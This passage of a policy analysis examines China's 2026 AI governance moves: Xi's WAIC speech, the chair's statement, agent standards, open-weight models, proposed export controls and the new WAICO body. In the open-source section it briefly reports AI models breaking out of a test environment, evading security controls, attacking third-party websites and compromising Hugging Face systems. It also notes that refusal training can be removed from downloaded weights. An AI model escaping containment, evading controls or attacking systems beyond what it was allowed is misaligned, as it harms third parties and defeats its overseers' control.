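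Xi also asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI (*neisheng he yansheng fengxian*, 内生和衍生风险). *Neisheng* means arising from within, and *yansheng* means derived. Xi gave no examples, but the first word would naturally cover faults in the system itself, such as unpredictable behavior, and the second would cover the effects of its use, such as fraud or job losses. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Kristy Loke translates the pair as risks "internal" and "external" to AI systems. Her translation fits *neisheng* well but *yansheng* only loosely, because a derived risk still originates in the technology.

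Near the end of the speech, in the Chinese text, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more firmly countries must hold to its proper direction, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控). The official English has "constantly refine", which sounds like routine upkeep, but the Chinese *jishi* (及时) means "in good time" and implies that the improvements could come too late.

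Even in Chinese, the sentence does not specify what might get out of control. Its topic is the development of AI technology, so *shikong* could refer to a system that escapes human control or to a technology that spreads faster than the state can supervise it.

### The objection to "overstretching" national security

Directly after demanding human control, Xi said countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The Chinese verb, *fanhua* (泛化), means to apply a concept too widely. He named no country, but American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China were evidently the main target. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports the remark alongside US and EU curbs on Chinese technology.

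The complaint is reasonable when a government cites security to protect a commercial lead. But advanced AI also has uses in war and hacking, and Xi offered no way to tell a genuine security measure from a pretext. Such a test would also apply to China. Graylin and colleagues cite reports in Reuters and the Financial Times, also from July, that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on their own most advanced models.

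### Pledges for the next five years

Xi made three pledges, and in the Chinese text all three cover a five-year period. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes. It will build centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional bodies: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It will also bring Mazu, its AI weather-warning system, into use in 30 countries.

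The training pledge is large by China's earlier standards. The government's October 2025 workshop had 38 participants. At that size, 5,000 places would take about 130 workshops, or 26 a year. Xi did not say how long a course must last, so a two-day seminar could count as much as a semester of study. He also gave no number, budget or location for the centres.

Whether China meets its target for Mazu depends on what counts as "use". If it means a working national system, China has promised to add 23 countries to the seven that had one in April. If cloud access is enough, China had met the target before Xi announced it, because more than 40 countries already had access.

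The Sinica Podcast's notes on Sacks and Triolo's discussion record "healthy skepticism about follow-through". Yao, writing almost six weeks after the speech, praises China's cooperative projects as sustained and visible but gives no figures for the new pledges. The deadline is 2031, so the more useful early evidence would be course lists, signed agreements for the centres and confirmation from governments receiving Mazu.

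### The chair's statement, point by point

The chair's statement repeats much of Xi's second observation and describes particular dangers in more detail. Four of its fifteen points (7 to 10) are mainly about safety, compared with one of thirteen in the 2025 Action Plan. The statement does not bind participants, but its wording shows what China wanted to put on record and whom China wanted to make responsible.

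In point 7, on human control, the chair says that "we" should develop laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, sort AI by type and level of risk, prevent malicious use, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The chair doesn't specify who "we" are. An observer could check whether a country has such laws and an emergency plan. Checking whether AI always remains under human control would first require a definition of human control and an agreed test for it, and the chair provided neither.

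Point 8 of the chair's statement is the only one that gives duties to companies. It describes threats from frontier AI to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The Action Plan had not named any of these as targets. The chair therefore wants the world's leading AI companies to be prudent in their research, fit their language models with "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely. Outside researchers could test whether a model refuses to help with an attack on a power grid, but the chair set no standard for passing such a test, and no company has to give the researchers access or publish its own results.

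The drafters probably had American companies in mind. Sinica Podcast's notes list Mythos, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, as the top Chinese grievance. But the wording also covers Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, which released its powerful Kimi K3 model just before the conference.

Under point 9, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks and make decisions with little supervision, must have clear limits on what they may decide and do. There must also be ways to trace their actions and raise an alarm. These are the easiest of the safety demands to check, because an engineer can look at an agent's permissions, read its activity logs and try to push it past its limits. The chair did not say whether the developer, the company that deploys the agent or a regulator should do the checking.

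Under point 10, states should jointly fight the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, a subject the Action Plan had left out. They should also set up crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale". Anyone could check whether such a system existed, but the chair did not propose an organisation to run it, set a deadline or define an emergency.

In point 14, the chair calls for faster work on security, industrial and ethical standards, and for countries to recognise one another's standards. Progress would be easy to follow because published standards and recognition agreements are public. In 2025 China had proposed that countries recognise one another's test results, which is a different step, because two countries can accept each other's rules as equivalent and still distrust each other's laboratories. Common testing has some support in China.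 Graylin and colleagues report that several people Alvin Wang Graylin met around the conference favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he had not suggested to them.

The other ten points are mostly about development and cooperation. In nearly all of them the people responsible are again "we".

| Point | What "we" should do | What an observer could check |
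|---|---|---|
| 1. Innovation | Let companies lead innovation; train AI professionals | Numbers trained, though there is no target |
| 2. Use of AI | Spread AI through industry, homes and public services | Rates of adoption, though there is no target |
| 3. Open source | Build open-source communities responsibly; respect companies' choices | Little, since "responsibly" has no definition |
| 4. Data | Create property rights in data; keep data traceable | Whether a country has passed such laws |
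| 5. Energy | Place computing clusters where new energy is plentiful; monitor the effects on the environment | Locations and published measurements |
| 6. Work | Assess the effect on jobs; teach AI skills; protect workers' rights | Whether governments publish assessments |
| 11. United Nations | Support the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel | Attendance, funding and nominations |
| 12. Trade | Consider international trade rules for AI; keep supply chains stable | Whether negotiations begin |
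| 13. Development | Carry out the 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building | Projects and the number of people they reach |
| 15. Culture | Respect differences between cultures and social systems | Almost nothing |

The English text of the chair's statement in Jiemian omits two of Xi's sharpest phrases, his mention of "loss of control" and his objection to overstretching national security. Point 12 contains a milder version of the second complaint, a wish that companies from all countries can compete fairly. In 2025, too, China used sharper language in the speech than in the written text.

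Yao reads the statement as a move from general principles to "more concrete objects and stages", and cites the passages on guardrails and agents. He is right about the objects, since critical infrastructure and agents are specific subjects. But the statement still lacks procedures, because the chair appointed no one to inspect models or agents and set no consequence for failing an inspection.

### The initiative on AI agents

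On the opening day, the NDRC published an action plan on AI development cooperation, and the internet regulator CAC and other organisations proposed a Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. The initiative's main aim is technical interoperability, meaning that agents from different companies and countries should be able to identify themselves, communicate and work together. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), the CAC wants common standards for this and shared infrastructure that does not tie users to one company or platform.

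The safeguards would apply to an agent's design, deployment and operation. They include cybersecurity measures, ethical requirements, protection of human dignity and clearer rules for sending data across borders. The CAC also proposes technical, financial and training support for developing countries. The initiative is not binding, and the CAC invites governments, companies and researchers to help write the standards.

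A common way to identify AI agents would serve safety as well as trade. If an agent books a flight, moves money or attacks a network, investigators need to know which agent acted and who runs it. The tracing in point 9 of the chair's statement depends on this information. Interoperability also creates a risk, because an agent that can connect to many systems can do damage in more of them.

The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had already issued domestic guidelines on agents in May, according to Yang's *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents* (2026). Two days before the conference, MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026) explained a series of national standards for connecting agents. Other countries would therefore join a discussion in which China already had a draft. That could save time, and it would also help Chinese companies if their existing designs became the international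 norm.

The forums at the conference discussed questions that technical standards cannot settle. In the smaller sessions that Samm Sacks describes for DigiChina, speakers asked whether AI agents should have legal status and liability. They also discussed whether humanoid robots should carry an identity number from manufacture until they are taken out of service, so that officials could monitor them. Agents also make data protection harder, because a person can hardly consent in advance to every use an agent will make of personal data.

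### The dispute over "loss of control"

Analysts disagree about whether Xi's language marks a change in policy. The case for a change begins with his wording. Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi spoke of losing control of AI specifically. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised the alarm only about future technologies in general. On 8 July, in a speech to scientists, he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from describing a possible danger to describing one that had already begun.

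Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, observes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks, if at all, whereas Xi made it the second of his four observations. She attributes the change to the progress of Chinese companies. In her account, officials saw little urgency in the dangers of the most capable systems while Chinese models lagged. As those models approach the frontier, China has a reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether action will follow, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

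Paul Triolo goes furthest, calling Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" in Graylin and colleagues and quoting a leading safety researcher who joked that he could have written the passage himself. As further evidence, Triolo says he saw laboratories, universities and standards bodies at the conference dividing up the work of testing advanced models, where foreign observers had earlier found scattered projects. He concedes that the most technically capable of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has no known legal power to demand access to other companies' models before release.

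Graylin attended the same conference and reached a different conclusion. His contacts close to the regulators told him that safety in practice means security and control of information. Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as complying with rules and largely left loss of control out of their priorities, although some safety institutes were paying it more attention. He therefore expects foreign proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thinks cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse is more promising.

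Arcesati also questions what the leadership means by control. An essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theoretical journal described control broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. This only partly overlaps with a common worry among Western safety researchers, that a system more capable than humans could pursue its own aims. Xi's mention of "inherent" risks could mean that he worries about flaws in how models are designed, but Arcesati does not consider it proof.

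China's leaders were familiar with the risk of losing control of AI before Xi himself warned of it publicly in 2026. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, raised it at the time of the 2025 conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Li Qiang also said that year that humans must stay in control.

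Graylin and Triolo can both be right, because they looked at different people. Xi's speech is good evidence of his priorities, and Chinese officials and companies watch such speeches for guidance. Graylin's interviews are evidence of what regulators and laboratories were doing that same week, before they could have responded to the speech. Both men relied on private conversations that nobody else can check. Regulation will be a better test of their readings than further speeches. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Triolo's reading will gain support if the new tests examine whether a model can deceive its operators or evade shutdown, and Graylin's will if they only add more questions about forbidden content.

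## Open-source AI in China's position

Since 2023 China has asked other countries both to keep AI under human control and to share it openly. These aims can conflict, because a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. The conflict mattered less while Chinese models were well behind the best American ones. By July 2026 Chinese models were close to the American ones, and in October the Chinese government proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the country's strongest models.

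### The clause from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called on countries to share knowledge about AI and make the technology public on open-source terms, without attaching conditions. The 2024 Shanghai Declaration favours openness and exchanges between researchers but has no clause on open source. The 2025 Action Plan discusses open source at much greater length. In it, China supports international open-source communities and shared technical documents. The plan also introduces the first limits, as it provides for safety guidelines and limits the free flow of technology to what is "non-sensitive".

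A month after that plan came out, Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, said other countries were increasingly adopting China's open-source work. According to CCTV+'s *China-AI/Global Cooperation* (2025), he promised to share technology with them and make it easier to use.

The chair's statement of July 2026, in the English version published in Jiemian, calls open source a vital path to inclusive AI but adds three qualifiers. Countries should encourage open-source ecosystems "in a responsible manner", respect "the independent choices of enterprises", and share research on the basis of sound intellectual property protection. With these qualifiers, a country or company could comply with the clause without publishing anything. The first allows a developer to withhold a dangerous model. The second allows a company to keep its model closed for any reason, though a foreign company could also cite it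 if its own government tried to stop it from using Chinese models. The third allows a developer to share a model but keep its training methods secret.

Kendra Schaefer wrote for DigiChina that Xi's sentence supporting open source was notable because observers had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could keep publishing their models. Rising training costs make it more tempting to sell access to a closed model, and more capable models are riskier to release. She concludes that China is not ready to give up open source yet.

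### The July 2026 action plan

On 17 July the NDRC and other departments issued the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development, a Chinese government document separate from the 2025 Action Plan and the chair's statement. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight areas: high-quality data, access to computing power, open-source ecosystems, the use of AI across the economy, training, rules and standards, safety governance, and "AI for Good".

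The plan's main open-source measure is to invite other countries to build open-source communities with China. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the resulting ecosystem should be open, secure and well governed. Developing countries would also get more help with digital and AI skills, and China would extend its domestic "AI Plus" programme into cooperation with other countries. The NDRC published ten case studies of earlier projects alongside the plan, the third such collection in three years.

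China Daily's summary mentions no budget, deadline or number of projects, whereas Xi made numerical pledges the same day. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably" a to-do list for the new organisation WAICO, although the plan does not name it. If so, the details may come later. The open-source part also depends on companies, which own the models and have so far decided whether to publish them.

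### Wider access or dependence

The main advantage of open weights for users is independence from the developer's service. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that a business can run such a model on its own machines, adapt it to its tasks, and keep more control over its data and costs. The Ugandan team that built its language system on one of Alibaba's models did this. In Zheng's *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that China's leading open-weight models are cheaper to run than American ones and can handle most tasks.

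Open weights give users less independence when the model is very large. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than a typical server with eight AI chips can hold. A small company or a poor country would have to rent computing power to run it, often from a foreign cloud provider. Open weights still help, because several providers can offer the same model and compete on price.

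Schaefer sees China's policy as strategic. She calls the popularity of Chinese open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, especially while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking. Rogier Creemers, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, similarly told Zheng that China hopes foreign users of its models will become a market for its other technology.

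Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish model weights. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express (*What Chinese AI model Kimi's success says about the next phase*) that open weights mainly help them reach developers, because their American rivals already have global cloud platforms and business customers. Publishing also eases the shortage of chips, since other companies then supply the computing power.

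Both readings are plausible, but dependence on a downloaded model is weaker than dependence on a mobile network or an online service. China cannot switch off a copy in Nairobi or Jakarta, and the owner can replace it with another model. Users depend more on future versions, because a company that has built its products around one family of models will want the next release, which the developer or the Chinese government can withhold.

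### How much the world uses them

Nobody has a full count of how much people outside China use Chinese open-weight models, because those who run a model privately don't report their use to anyone. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one person may download a model many times and a single download may serve thousands of people.

The evidence from 2026 is therefore indirect, but it points to wide use. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba's Qwen series is among the most downloaded open-weight model families. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, sells its models through Amazon's cloud service in the United States. In July, when the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models, 179 start-ups and technology founders signed a letter opposing a ban on foreign models. The signatories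 have an interest in cheap models, but the speed of their response suggests that Chinese models were already in use.

Criminals use the models too. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, announced Kimi K3 just before the 2026 conference opened. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reported the news on the evening of 16 July in the United States, which was already 17 July in Shanghai. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot presented it as the world's largest open-weight model. DigiChina's editors call the release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference, but offer only the timing as evidence.

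At first, users could reach K3 only through Moonshot's own service. Demand exceeded the company's computing capacity, and within three days Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, and later accounts describe K3 as an open-weight model. Zheng reports that it has an MIT licence, which lets anyone change, redistribute and sell the model. But Zheng wrote six days before the planned release, so the final terms may have been different.

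K3 came close to the best American models in at least one test of practical work. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came third on GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, with a score of 1,687. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1,815) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 1,748) but beat Claude Opus 4.8 (1,600). Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $15 per million of output, which News Anyway describes as well below the price of comparable American models. Moonshot also claimed that K3 made about 2.5 times better use of scale than its predecessor because of two design changes. Analysts at Bank of America saw K3 as evidence that Chinese developers could make large gains despite their shortage of chips.

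Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. According to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the allegation by late July. If the allegation is true, K3 shows that Chinese developers can evade the chip controls, and is weaker evidence that they can do without the restricted chips.

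The second accusation concerned distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Anthropic said Moonshot had illicitly extracted the capabilities of its Claude model this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese firms of theft by distillation and said sanctions were "on the table", as Thorbecke reports in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*. China's Commerce Ministry responded on 27 July by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism". Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, signed a letter that defended open models and described distillation as a widely used technique.

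Americans were also divided over what to do about Chinese open-weight models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy and a former adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration's best move would be to create regulatory risk for businesses that used them. He later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the idea "completely unacceptable" and accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Three months later, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still described American sanctions only as a possibility.

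Ball also wrote that he was surprised China still allowed companies to publish such capable models, given the risks. He works for a competitor of Moonshot, but by then Chinese officials were also asking whether to keep allowing it.

### Why open weights are hard to control

A developer that offers a model online usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds filters and account checks. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and remove much of the refusal behaviour with a modest amount of further training. The developer cannot see what that person does or cut off their access. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work.

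This makes the demands in the chair's statement for guardrails, traceable agents and human control difficult to meet. Users can remove a published model's guardrails, and activity logs exist only if the user keeps them. Someone still controls the model, but that person may be a criminal. Apart from the phrase "in a responsible manner", the statement does not connect these demands with its support for open source.

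The few independent results from 2026 raise the same problem. Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had evaded security controls and attacked third-party websites that summer, so the British result does not show that Chinese models behave worse. But Anthropic can restrict access to its own models, whereas anyone who runs a copy of K3 has to contain it themselves.

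Open models also help defenders. In July, during an evaluation, an OpenAI agent compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face said it used GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), in its response. Thorbecke argues that an American ban would deprive researchers of such tools while leaving everyone else free to use them. This is a good argument against one country banning models that are already public, but a weaker one for publishing the next, more dangerous model, because the developer can still prevent its spread by not releasing it.

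Chinese developers have started to hold some capabilities back. Ding and Anderson write that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing an ability gives more protection than training a model to refuse, because a user has to rebuild the ability instead of unlocking it. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights, though it may also have had a commercial motive, because a closed flagship brings in more revenue. In August, Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights.

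### The proposed export controls

On 8 July, nine days before Xi's speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The officials had also brought up tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Anthropic's Mythos model had added to their concern about protecting Chinese AI.

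On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology formally proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17.

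Under the draft, a large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency.

The licence would cover the weights as well as source code, model design and methods for faster training. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the most heavily trained Chinese models have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, about a fifth of the first threshold. Only four Chinese models, including K3, exceed the second threshold, and a developer could stay under it by building a slightly smaller model.

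The third test is the vaguest because the ministries do not name the rankings. The possible measures include how often people use a model and how safe it is, so a small model could need a licence because it ranked tenth in the world for safety.

A model's treatment would also depend on how it leaves China. The table combines the draft with the Commerce Ministry's explanations, as reported by The Straits Times, Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* and The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*.

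| How foreigners would get the technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They use the model through a website, app or cloud service | Broadly outside the controls |
| They download weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| A Chinese company publishes a new open-source model that meets a test | Export; the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development |
| A Chinese company runs a covered model on its own servers abroad | Export; an automatic licence is possible |
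| A Chinese company gives a covered model's private weights to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |
| They acquire AI tools for writing malicious code that can attack critical systems | Banned if the tools meet the specified thresholds |

K3's public weights would remain free to use. Its successor's status is less clear because the exemption covers only public technology. A new model becomes public only when the company releases it, and that release may itself be the export. With an automatic licence, the company could release the model once it had registered. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on this arrangement until the final rules are in force.

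Researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked whether they may still train or run their best models on foreign-owned servers, according to The Standard. Many depend on these servers because they cannot import the most advanced Nvidia chips. One person briefed on the matter said developers might, in the worst case, need separate domestic and overseas versions of the same downloadable model.

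By early December 2026, only a temporary registration rule was in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies before exporting them, including when they license model weights to a foreign user or sell the company that owns the technology to a foreign buyer. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. The consultation on the proposed licences and bans closed on 15 November. A source told Reuters that China was expected to adopt them by the end of the year, but on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as proposals.

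### Safety, know-how or revenue

The Commerce Ministry justifies the controls on safety grounds. Its spokesperson said they would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and warned that non-state groups could use AI to attack infrastructure. Safety explains the ban on malicious-code tools well, but it explains the rules for large models less well, since neither size nor popularity measures danger. The ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source work, even though publishing weights is the riskiest way to release a dangerous model.

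The rules for large models look more like protection of know-how. They cover methods for training models and running them efficiently, and a related item covers ways to coordinate more than 10,000 chips. The registration rule also applies when a foreign buyer takes over a Chinese company's technology. Earlier in 2026, China had ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. ChinaTalk says that in recent years China has mostly used the catalogue to list technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which its dominance gives it leverage over other countries. This use fits Schaefer's reading better than the language of shared public goods.

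It is harder to tell whether the draft is meant to protect revenue or know-how. Under it, companies could keep selling online access to their models while the technology stayed in China. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the leadership prefers this arrangement and that the market was already moving towards it. The draft would suit companies that want to sell access to closed models, but this does not prove that the ministries wrote it for that purpose.

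Rebecca Arcesati wrote for DigiChina in July that it was unclear whether the restrictions under discussion were motivated by concern about unsafe AI or about leaking technology. The October draft supports the second explanation more strongly, at least for large models. Chinese leaders may not separate the two so sharply. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi treated protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security, and the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", can cover both that concern and the danger from a model that helps hackers.

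## The World AI Cooperation Organization

Supporting open source is also one of WAICO's stated functions. WAICO is the only part of China's position on AI governance that rests on a treaty. The Chinese and Russian governments describe its work as coordinating national policies, aligning technical standards and helping members to use AI. Neither mentions a power to make binding rules. In early December 2026, WAICO was still being set up. It had 38 signatories, at least two of which had completed national approval, and its governing body was due to meet for the first time later that month.

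### From proposal to signature

Li Qiang proposed the organization at WAIC on 26 July 2025 and said China was considering Shanghai for its headquarters. On 1 November, Xi raised the plan in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies that includes the United States. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on a Xinhua report, calls this the first time China's top leader had formally presented the plan at a multilateral summit.

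According to the same account, Xi wanted the organisation to provide "public goods" on AI through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti went further, reporting that the new body could itself work out international rules for AI. The Chinese wording could mean that, but it could also mean a much weaker arrangement in which members compare their national rules and adjust them where they see fit.

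Caixin Global, the English-language service of a Chinese business magazine, reports that the project sped up after China and Zambia promoted AI capacity-building at UN headquarters in New York. In June 2026, Xinhua reported that China was stepping up preparations and welcomed all parties to join.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the Russian presidential office, as Russia's signatory. The news agency New Day reports that the Russian government's press service named the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, instead. The press service is more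 likely to be right about who signed for its own government.

The signing came less than a year after Li's speech. A text that 29 governments can accept that quickly probably requires little of them.

### What the agreement sets up

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but this does not make it a UN agency or give the UN authority over it.

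Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes WAICO as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. That is fair only if "organisation" means a body founded by treaty, because governments had worked together since 2020 in the Global Partnership on AI, which has no treaty of its own.

WAICO membership is open to countries regardless of their political systems or values, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The same principle appears throughout China's earlier texts. This openness distinguishes WAICO from the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

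Accounts from the Russian side describe WAICO's functions most clearly. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional body for communications in post-Soviet states, lists three main ones: harmonising technical standards, ensuring that AI products work together, and supporting open source. The Russian government uses softer verbs, saying that WAICO will increase agreement between standards, promote interoperability and encourage work on open source. WAICO could promote interoperability with only meetings and publications, but it would need some way to make members comply in order to ensure it.

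The Russian news site Klerk adds more practical tasks for WAICO: helping countries exchange experience and technology and align their national strategies, starting joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. Chinese officials describe the organization in similar terms. In *世界人工智能合作组织（WAICO）推进会成功召开*, a report for a Chinese economic newspaper, Zhang Shouying (2026) writes that members will *duijie xietiao* (对接协调), roughly "align and coordinate", their strategies, rules and standards.

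An international organisation can bind its members only if they gave it that power in the founding treaty. All of these accounts describe WAICO as arranging cooperation, and some allow for recommended standards, but none describes a power to legislate. Zhang writes that WAICO will help to form a global governance framework with broad agreement, but states would still have to negotiate and accept it.

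Safety is part of WAICO's purpose but features little in its reported functions. According to the regional news agency Tatar-inform, Russia's government lists promoting "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI among the organisation's aims. Neither government's summary mentions frontier model testing, accident reporting, inspections or loss of control. The chair's statement from the same week in July was more specific about language models and AI agents.

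Technical standards are the most obvious way for WAICO to take up safety, because they can specify how to test a model as well as how to connect it to other systems. Caixin Global reports that Guterres called at the conference for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. WAICO could work on these without the power to enforce them. Laboratories in its member states would need to use the same tests and accept each other's results.

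The official summaries do not cover voting, members' contributions or withdrawal. These details matter because the members are so unequal. China is the only one with companies near the frontier of AI, while Lesotho and Laos have hardly any AI industry. If each member has one vote, the African states will be the largest group. If decisions require consensus, any member can block them, whether China or Lesotho. Funding may matter more than the voting rule. If China pays for most of the work, it will choose much of it however the members vote, because countries that want computing power depend on whoever is willing to provide it.

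### Who signed and who stayed out

The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti named all 29 original signatories but did not specify which of the two Congos signed. Eight more states signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table groups these 37 states by region.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
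|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Southeast Asia | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Central Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | None |
| Rest of Asia | China, Oman, Pakistan | Iran |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
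| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Thirteen of the 37 countries are in Africa and seven are in Southeast Asia. The group extends beyond China's close partners. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large democracies that also deal extensively with Western governments, and Vietnam and Malaysia have maritime territorial disputes with China. A body that promises access to technology without political conditions has an additional attraction for Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba, which are all under American sanctions.

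No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first signatories, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out, and none is among the eight that followed. South Korea, where Xi presented the plan, has not signed either. Only six of the 21 APEC economies, including China, have signed.

The absence of some developing countries is more awkward for an organisation that aims to represent the Global South. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are missing, although all three belong to BRICS with China. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference the day after the signing, but Thailand was not among the 29 signatories, so a government can evidently welcome Chinese help with AI without joining.

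In mid-November, shortly before an APEC summit in Shenzhen, Ambassador Xie Feng wrote in People's Daily that China hoped other countries, including the United States, would join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, a Ukrainian summary of a South China Morning Post report, says observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains against China.

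China had little to lose by inviting the United States. If the United States declined, China could still say that it had excluded nobody. If it accepted, it would be a late member of an organisation based in Shanghai whose founding text it had not helped to write. American membership would also change what WAICO could do about frontier AI, since both leading AI powers would then be members. The invitation would therefore be more useful if it came with a proposal on safety for the two countries to discuss there.

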